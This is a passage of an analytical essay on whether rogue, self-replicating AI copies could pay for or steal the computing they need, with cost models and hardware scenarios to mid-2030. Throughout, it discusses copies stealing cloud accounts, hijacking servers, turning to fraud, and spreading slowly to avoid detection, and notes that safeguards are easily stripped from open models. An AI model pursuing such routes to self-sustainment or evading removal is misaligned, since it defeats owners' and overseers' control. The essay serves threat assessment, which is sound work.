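An agent that finds customers still has to finish the work. Ord originally proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, which would make long jobs almost impossible. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now considers it more likely that the risk falls as the agent gets further into the task. Stakenborg's *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (2026), which revises an earlier estimate after advice from Ord, explores what this means for profit. The chance of success in the revised model is

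*P* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*κ*),

where *t* is the number of hours the job would take a person and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon in hours. The number *κ* describes how the risk changes during the job. At 1 the risk is constant, and at lower values it declines. Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data puts *κ* at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Stakenborg uses 0.7 and assumes that an agent spends $17.60 on inference for each hour of human work it attempts. On average the agent needs 1/*P* attempts, so its cost per finished job rises much faster than the length of the job. With a *T* of five hours, the results are:

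| Length of job | Chance of success | Agent's cost per finished job | Human's cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | $22 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 38% | $369 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | $3,375 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 5% | $13,744 | $6,000 |

The agent's cost advantage disappears when a job takes a person about 24 working hours. Doubling *T* to ten hours would cut the cost of the 40-hour job to $4,385, while halving the price of inference would cut it only to $6,872. Stakenborg concludes that cheaper inference cannot overcome this barrier, but that is too strong for week-long jobs. A fivefold fall in prices over a year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, would cut the cost of the 40-hour job to about $2,750, less than a person would cost. An 80-hour job would still cost $35,000, compared with $12,000 for a person.

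Companies that use agents also pay people to check the results. If a person spends 12 minutes reviewing each hour's worth of work, the review costs $30, more than the inference. A rogue instance would have no such staff, so it would cost less to run, but its customers would have to find the mistakes. Stakenborg considers an agent that uses a second AI to check its work. With a *T* of 40 hours and week-long jobs, half of the agent's attempts succeed and the checker catches 45% of the failures, so about 64% of the delivered work is good. In the model, the pair would make a profit of $2 million to $3 million a year.

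That profit depends on finding customers who pay a human's price of $6,000 a job and keep coming back even though more than a third of the work is bad. Dividing the monthly profit by the profit per job gives about 60 jobs a month, from some nine regular clients. Neither sami nor the agent in the Manifund trial reported any regular clients. The estimate therefore shows that an agent with an established business could make money after paying for computing, but it provides no evidence that an agent can establish one.

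Stakenborg treats setting up the business as a 160-hour job. With a *T* of 40 hours, which he projects for November 2027, a single attempt would have a 16% chance of success, and ten attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. (Elsewhere the essay gives 12.5% for a single attempt, but the formula yields 16%.) The 83% figure applies only if the attempts fail independently, and an agent that failed because it couldn't pass an identity check would probably fail the same way every time.

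The projected dates may be too late. The essay starts from a *T* of five hours in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months, which gives 16 hours in early 2027. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, although METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. With a *T* of 16 hours, a single attempt at the 160-hour job would succeed 3% of the time, and ten attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one success. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and they don't require a model to win a stranger's trust or keep a payment account open.

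### The argument from competition

Some sceptics accept that models will become cheaper and more capable but still expect unaided copies to lose money. Anyone can rent accelerators or buy tokens, they argue, so a copy has to bid for computing against every company that wants it, then sell its work to customers who can hire those same companies. A copy with no special skill or knowledge offers nothing that better-funded competitors lack, and the leading models keep getting larger and more expensive to host.

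Someone with access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become rich, because no other program could write nearly as well. A business built on GPT-3 today would fail, because its competitors use better models such as Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. By the same reasoning, a future model that could support itself in today's economy might be unable to do so in the economy of its own time. Sceptics also point out that few people earn a passive income by letting an AI model run, despite many articles that promise one.

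Copies that run from their own weights face a further disadvantage because cloud providers cut costs by batching requests. Running a lone copy of a small model can cost more than ten times as much per token as a cloud provider charges. If competition pushes the price of routine work towards the provider's costs, the copy loses money on every job, even when its work is just as good.

Sami's bids at the agent marketplace, for example, were for about $30 each. Against 16 to 29 equally good rivals, a bid would win between one time in 17 and one time in 30, which would make it worth $1 to $1.76 on average. Sami would have had to place 7 to 15 bids a day to cover its computing costs, and each bid would itself have used tokens.

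### Niches and crime

Qu and colleagues accept that agents can't yet support themselves reliably, but argue that an agent only needs to make money in one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. Human freelancers show that a seller doesn't have to be the best, since customers rarely compare every offer and often stay with someone who has done acceptable work before.

Part of the argument also doesn't apply to an API-based copy, because it can buy the same models as its competitors at the same list prices. It pays no salaries or office rent. But it faces account closures, and it can't sign a contract or appear in court, which may matter to customers for anything larger than a small job.

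The niche reply shows that some copies could survive, but it is weaker support for the claim that many would. Copies of one model have the same skills and look for the same customers. A niche worth $1 million a year could support at most about 20 copies that each cost $140 a day, or about 180 at $15 a day, and fewer if other sellers took part of it. To grow beyond that, copies would have to find new niches as fast as they filled the old ones.

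Ordinary market competition doesn't set the income from crime, because fraud victims don't compare offers as someone buying a website can, and most well-funded companies stay out of the business. A scam that took $500 from one person would pay for more than three days on two H100s, or three weeks on a rented gaming computer. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for steady income could drift into spam, phishing or other fraud because these pay better than honest work. They regard training in legal and ethical limits as a partial safeguard.

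An agent that turned to crime would still face competition. Fraudsters who already have stolen data, accounts for moving money and experienced staff would be hard to beat, and sceptics expect some governments to let friendly hackers use the best models. Banks and email companies can also buy better models to protect their customers. There is little direct evidence on how well an unaided agent would do at crime. Masumori and colleagues saw none of their six agents pursue harmful escalation or seize resources, but they monitored the agents and could halt them at any time. One agent nearly became a victim when it accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender.

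### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Theft of computing changes premise 3 more than fraud does. A copy that steals computing pays almost nothing for accelerators or tokens, so it no longer needs customers, and higher rents or better-funded competitors cannot bankrupt it. The population then grows as long as copies find new hosts faster than owners recover the old ones.

Finding a host can still cost as much as renting one when suitable machines are scarce. At the 3,000 attempts per working copy estimated earlier for Qwen3.6-27B, and $1 of computing per attempt, a new host would cost $3,000. An A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the copy would have to keep the stolen server for 63 to 125 days to recover that cost. If better information reduced the search to 30 attempts, this would take about a day.

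People have been stealing computing on a large scale for years. *LLMjacking*, a report by the cloud security company Sysdig (2024), described how intruders used stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial AI models. Sysdig estimated that an undetected attack could, in the worst case, cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. That would pay for about 950 agents using Claude Opus 5.5 around the clock at $2 an hour each.

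In 2021, Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to American prosecutors. He pleaded guilty in December 2024. He had persuaded the companies to give him larger computing allowances and let him pay later, and he put them off when they asked about the unpaid bills. At October 2026 rents, $3.5 million would keep 110 copies running for eight months on two H100s each. Parks's method relied on talking to the companies' staff, so a copy using it would need some skill at deception.

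Stolen computing is worth more to a rogue copy than to most thieves, because the copy can use it directly instead of converting it into money. In 2022, Sysdig calculated that a group called TeamTNT had made about $8,100 by mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud machines, less than 2% of the roughly $430,000 it cost the machines' owners. However, mining can run on ordinary processors, so many hijacked machines would be poor hosts for a large model.

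Owners do notice stolen use, often when they see the bill. An API-based copy that used $48 of tokens a day would add 0.5% to the bill of a company that spends $10,000 a day, which could go unnoticed for months, but it would double the bill of a firm that normally spends $48 a day. Spending limits and automatic alerts can stop an intruder within hours. If a stolen account lasted three days on average, ten copies that each used one account at a time would need about 1,200 accounts a year. The AI provider also processes all the text the copies send, so it could learn to recognise them and close many of their accounts at once.

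A rogue AI can avoid the AI provider by hijacking servers, but servers with enough memory are usually busy, and their users are likely to notice the lost capacity. Botnets of cheap devices are easier to assemble, but each device contributes very little.

A rogue copy would also face competition for stolen computing. In early 2025 Microsoft named several members of a group that had used Microsoft customers' credentials to get into AI services and resold the access. Cryptocurrency-mining malware commonly removes rival miners from a machine it infects, and it might remove a language model too. But a copy that finds an exposed password itself doesn't have to outbid anyone for it, so a lack of money is less of a handicap here than in the rental market.

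A copy could also combine theft with income. In the example with two H100s, a copy that earns $120 a day loses $20 a day if it pays for everything. If it ran on stolen accounts one day in three and paid no rent on those days, its average costs would fall from $140 to $96 a day. Its surplus of $24 a day would pay for another host every 58 days, so the population would grow if the average copy lasted at least 84 days.

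## How far the limit holds by 2030

If the model a copy runs on gets smaller, the copy needs less income and can use more of the machines it breaks into. How much of the hardware limit remains in 2030 depends on the size of the smallest model above the capability floor, the memory and speed of common devices, and the cost per hour. Extending recent trends gives a rough projection to mid-2030. From here on, ≈ marks a calculated figure, and "assume" marks an input without a source.

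### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). A month later Zhou and Freeman made a narrower, more testable forecast. They predicted that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, installed a much smaller model on the nodes of Anthropic's emulated network while running on a separate server. The forecast doesn't extend to commercial data centres, where Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication.

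According to Tom's Hardware, Zhou and Freeman measured past improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The extrapolation divides the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best small model by the points small models gain each year, to estimate how many years small models need to catch up. Scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check of this estimate.

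| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | December 2024 | 131.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | June 2026 | 152.0 |

From Gemma 2 27B to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best score in this size class rose by about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining gap of about 7 points would close in about seven months, in November 2026. Starting from Gemma 4 31B instead moves the date to about February 2027. Both of the newest models slightly exceed 30 billion parameters. The scores have margins of error of about two to three points, and taking those margins at their extremes gives a range from about June 2026 to about March 2027. Anthropic's date is therefore a fair extension of the trend if the index measures the right thing.

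### Why the index is a rough proxy

The index doesn't measure replication, and it ranks some models in the wrong order for that task. In the break-in experiments by Palisade Research, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, although GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher on the ECI (156.5 to 155.0). So a small model that reaches 152 might be much better or much worse than GLM-5.2 at taking over a TV box.

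Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of small models, which developers often tune to particular tests. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52%, compared with Claude's 77%. A rogue instance would need broad ability, since nobody can predict which problems it would face.

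Another calculation from the ECI data gives a later date. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 144.8 in July 2025, and less than nine months later a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 145.0. The size needed for that score fell about 6.7-fold, a rate of about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model would match GLM-5.2 in about September 2027. Chris Canal of EquiStamp gave Engadget an estimate of about the summer of 2027, which may prove more accurate than Anthropic's. However, Epoch's table omits many small models, including Qwen3.6-27B, so the required size could be falling faster than this calculation suggests.

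This rate can't last until 2030. Four more years of it would put GLM-5.2's ability into a model with ≈19 million parameters, less than a sixth the size of the smallest GPT-2, which had trouble keeping to a subject in 2019. Small models will stop catching up at some size, but nobody knows which. Developers can also add capability without changing the size. GLM-5 had 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and GLM-5.2 is the same size on both counts. The score rose from 146.2 to 152.0 in four months, so a machine that could hold the first model could host a more capable copy without extra memory.

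No model of 30 billion parameters or fewer was known to have completed Anthropic's full sequence by the end of October 2026, when both outside experts in Engadget's article still described self-replicating models as a future development. Whether a small model has succeeded depends on which steps are required, though. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already broken into a server and copied itself in a third of its runs, using a data-centre GPU. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan et al., 2026) described a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over. Neither result shows that a small model can copy itself from one cheap device to the next.

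Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take the forecast. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found the prospect of an improvising worm troubling despite the controlled conditions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to study but said its likelihood is unknown.

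### How far open models trail

A copy can only use weights it can get, so the lag between closed and open models sets the earliest date for most weight-based copies. The next table compares each of four open models with the first closed model to score at least as high on the ECI.

| Open model | Released | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | ≈4 months |
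| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | ≈7 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | o3, April 2025 | ≈12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | o1, December 2024 | ≈15 months |

The first two need a data-centre server or something close to it, while the other two fit on a good home computer at 4 bits. Moving from a server to a home computer therefore puts a copy roughly another half-year to a year behind. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* finds a similar lag for large models, based on their practical use as coding agents. It considers GLM-5.2 the first open model to pass the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about 7 months earlier, in November 2025.

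The founder of Z.ai expects open models to match Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, before the first quarter of 2027, a lag of less than about 7 months. He has a product to promote, but his estimate is consistent with recent lags.

A shortage of chips in China could lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest open models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in the year for all its customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. Companies could also stop publishing their best weights, for business reasons or because a government required it. That would stop the size of a sufficiently capable open model from falling further, but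 people would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

### Memory, accelerators and hourly cost

The memory of gaming cards grows much more slowly than AI models shrink. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in both 2020 and 2022, and 32 GB in 2025. Extending the trend to 2030 gives ≈45 GB if it starts in 2020, or ≈60 GB if it starts in 2022. Among computers with large unified memory, the last two generations of the Mac Studio both have a maximum of 512 GB. Most of the growth in the number of possible hosts would therefore have to come from AI models getting smaller.

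Cheap devices may improve more in speed than in memory. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in chips for running small models. A copy on such a device would avoid the slow processors that limited Anthropic's TV boxes to 0.39 tokens a second.

These trends depend on the price of memory. It is uncertain how long the 2026 shortage will last, and new memory factories take years to build. If the shortage lasts until 2030, manufacturers will have little reason to put more memory into a TV box or a laptop than its normal use requires.

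The growth of data centres makes a long shortage of memory more likely. The world had ≈31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. Four more years at that rate would give ≈1.4 billion. At 80 GB each, as on an actual H100, they would need as much memory as ≈7 billion computers with 16 GB each. Newer chips don't have exactly the same ratio of memory to arithmetic, but the total is so large that accelerator growth will probably slow before 2030 unless memory production expands enormously. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would still give ≈160 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030.

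Building more accelerators adds data-centre servers that could host a rogue copy, but it also uses memory that would otherwise go into home computers. A world that builds accelerators as fast as it can might therefore have many servers that can run a large copy and relatively few home computers that can.

The hourly cost of a given machine has no clear downward trend, since GPU rental prices rose during 2026 and memory became more expensive. A minimal copy gets cheaper mainly when its model fits on a cheaper machine. The measured cost of a fixed capability has fallen between 40% and 13-fold a year, but moving to cheaper machines can't sustain that fall indefinitely, because even a very small model needs some device to run on. Once the device costs less than a cent an hour, other expenses such as accounts, fees and failed attempts make up most of the cost.

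### A floor that rises

Anthropic's forecast treats GLM-5.2's ability as a fixed target. The capability needed to survive may instead rise as defences improve. If small models are *G* points below the floor, gain *g* points a year and face a floor that rises by *f* points a year, they reach it after

*G* / (*g* − *f*) years.

If *f* is as large as *g*, they never reach it.

The floor may already be higher than GLM-5.2's level, because nobody has shown any model surviving for months without help. Suppose the true floor in October 2026 was the level of that month's best models, ≈167 on Epoch's trend line. Small models, on their own trend, would have been at ≈151, or ≈16 points below it. They would reach a fixed floor in ≈January 2028. If defences raised the floor by 5 points a year, small models would reach it in ≈November 2028, and if defences raised it by 10 points a year, at about the end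 of 2032.

There are reasons to expect some rise. AI agents can find and repair security flaws as well as exploit them, and The Decoder reports that Palisade expects such agents to dominate both attack and defence. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify the owners of infected devices and restrict their connections to a short list of safe websites, a measure that worked well against Mirai. Since 2024 the United Kingdom has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, so devices sold before the ban will be at least six years old by mid-2030. Copies of one model are also alike, which helps defenders recognise them. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech points out that older worms could change their own code and behaviour, and thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same.

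Safeguards built into open models will probably do little to limit rogue copies. EquiStamp and the research organisation FAR.AI found that, in Canal's words, "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

The rise will also be uneven. A bank can update its defences every week, but an off-brand TV box may never receive an update. A copy that stays on neglected devices would face a floor that hardly rises, but it would have only weak hardware. It could further reduce the risk of discovery by spreading slowly. Anthropic considers this trade-off between stealth and speed an advantage for defenders.

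### Three scenarios for mid-2030

All three scenarios assume that small models keep gaining 12.5 points a year. They differ in how high the floor is and how fast it rises.

| | Slow | On trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor in October 2026 (assumed) | best models of that month, ≈167 | best models of that month, ≈167 | GLM-5.2, 152 |
| Rise of the floor per year (assumed) | 10 points | 5 points | none |
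| Floor in mid-2030 | ≈204 | ≈185 | 152 |
| Size of a sufficient model (assumed) | 744B, 40B active | 27B to 35B | 4B |
| Weights at 4 bits | ≈372 GB | ≈14 to 18 GB | ≈2 GB |
| Memory supply (assumed) | short until 2030 | recovers slowly | plentiful |
| Typical host | 512 GB unified-memory computer or data-centre server | gaming computer, or ordinary computer with 32 GB | TV box, phone or camera with an AI chip |
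| Cost per hour, owned | ≈$0.58 | ≈$0.05 to ≈$0.25 | ≈$0.004 |
| Cost per hour, rented | ≈$2.20 | ≈$0.13 to ≈$0.61 | ≈$0.01 |
| Such machines in existence | ≈200,000 computers and ≈4 million servers | ≈100 million | 3 billion |

The costs assume that the hardware lasts four years, that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and, for the rented machines, that the owner wants to earn back the purchase price within a year. The slow scenario assumes that a 512 GB computer costs 50% more than in late 2026, or about $18,500. The range in the middle column runs from a $1,000 computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory, which draws 100 watts, to the gaming computer with an RTX 5090. The fast scenario assumes a $100 device that draws 8 watts.

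For the machine counts, the slow scenario assumes that each year for four years, people buy 50,000 computers with 512 GB. It also assumes that the stock of accelerators grows 1.5-fold a year and that an average server supplies 40 H100-equivalents. The middle column assumes that half of the 132 million gaming computers on Steam and 30% of the 100 million Macs will have at least 32 GB by 2030. Google counted three billion active Android devices in 2021, most of them phones.

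These counts include every machine with enough memory, whether or not a copy could break into it. The Kimwolf botnet's two million devices equal ≈0.07% of the three billion in the fast scenario. If copies could take over 0.1% of the machines in each scenario, they would have ≈4,000 servers and a few hundred large computers in the slow scenario, ≈100,000 computers in the middle one, and ≈3 million devices in the fast one.

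The slow scenario could still produce many instances, because each of those servers could run 100 agents or more by batching, for a total of ≈400,000. But the servers' owners pay thousands of dollars a month for them and would want to find out why they had slowed down. In the fast scenario the copies would be far more numerous and much weaker. At the 1 GB a second or less that Anthropic's TV boxes seem to have read from memory, a 4B model would write at most ≈0.5 tokens a second. On a device with the Raspberry Pi 5's memory bandwidth, the limit would be ≈8 tokens a second.

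By mid-2030, small models would be at ≈198 in all three scenarios. This is well above the floor in the middle column, so a model smaller than 27 billion parameters might be enough, and more machines could host it. But the calculation extends a straight line for almost four years on an index that measures replication imperfectly. If small models gained only 8 points a year and the floor rose by 5, they would close the gap in ≈5 years instead of ≈2, and the slow column would describe 2030 better.

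The middle scenario seems the most plausible of the three for a copy that must survive active attempts to remove it. The fast scenario may also hold for neglected household devices, where much less skill could be enough.

### What would remain of the objection

For a minimal copy, the absolute version of the objection will probably no longer hold by 2030. In the middle and fast scenarios, a sufficiently capable model runs on an ordinary computer or something cheaper. Even in the slow scenario, it runs at up to ≈60 tokens a second on an expensive desktop computer. The objection would hold only if a copy needed a model too large for any machine outside a data centre to survive. That would mean defences had improved faster than open models of every size.

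For a copy at the level of the newest closed models, the absolute version of the limit probably still holds. Developers don't publish the size of these models, but if one has 10 trillion parameters, it would take up ≈5,000 GB at 4 bits. That is ≈80 to ≈110 times the memory of the best gaming card projected for 2030 from the trend. A thief would need ≈11 hours to move such a file over a gigabit-per-second connection, and the traffic that worried the experts in Live Science would be a real obstacle.

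The economic limit weakens at different speeds for the two kinds of copy. A minimal copy would pay between ≈$3 and ≈$15 a day for a rented machine in the middle scenario, and ≈$0.30 in the fast one. The agent sami, from the Japanese trial in which agents had to manage their own budgets, earned ≈$0.65 a day in 2026. That would cover computing in the fast scenario but not in the middle one. Income may also fall, because customers could run the same cheap models themselves. A minimal copy in the middle scenario would still need to find better-paid work, commit fraud or steal its computing. Guan and colleagues stress that an attacker whose worm runs on stolen machines pays nothing extra for each new infection, although a failed search for hosts still takes up the copies' time.

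A lone frontier-level copy would quickly go bankrupt if it paid for its own machines. Four servers with eight B200s each could hold the assumed 10 trillion parameters. At the October 2026 rental price, they would cost ≈$272 an hour, or ≈$6,500 a day. Future servers will hold more, so fewer could be needed, but leading developers are likely to use the extra memory for larger models. If 100 instances shared one set of weights, the cost would fall to ≈$65 a day each, but this only helps a group that can find enough profitable work for all its members.

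The relative version of the limit holds best. On Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, the leading models would score ≈219 in mid-2030. A copy with GLM-5.2's ability on a cheap device would be ≈67 points behind them, a larger gap than the ≈40 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the leading models of October 2026. The best model on a gaming computer would be ≈21 points behind, or about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Such a copy could survive where nobody is looking, but would do badly against a company or government that used then-current models to find it.

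A stolen frontier model is the exception, because it starts out as capable as its rivals. If the recent lag holds, open models would catch up with it after ≈4 to ≈7 months, and models that fit on a home computer after ≈12 to ≈15 months. The thief would then have no advantage, but the copy would still need 5,000 GB of accelerator memory.
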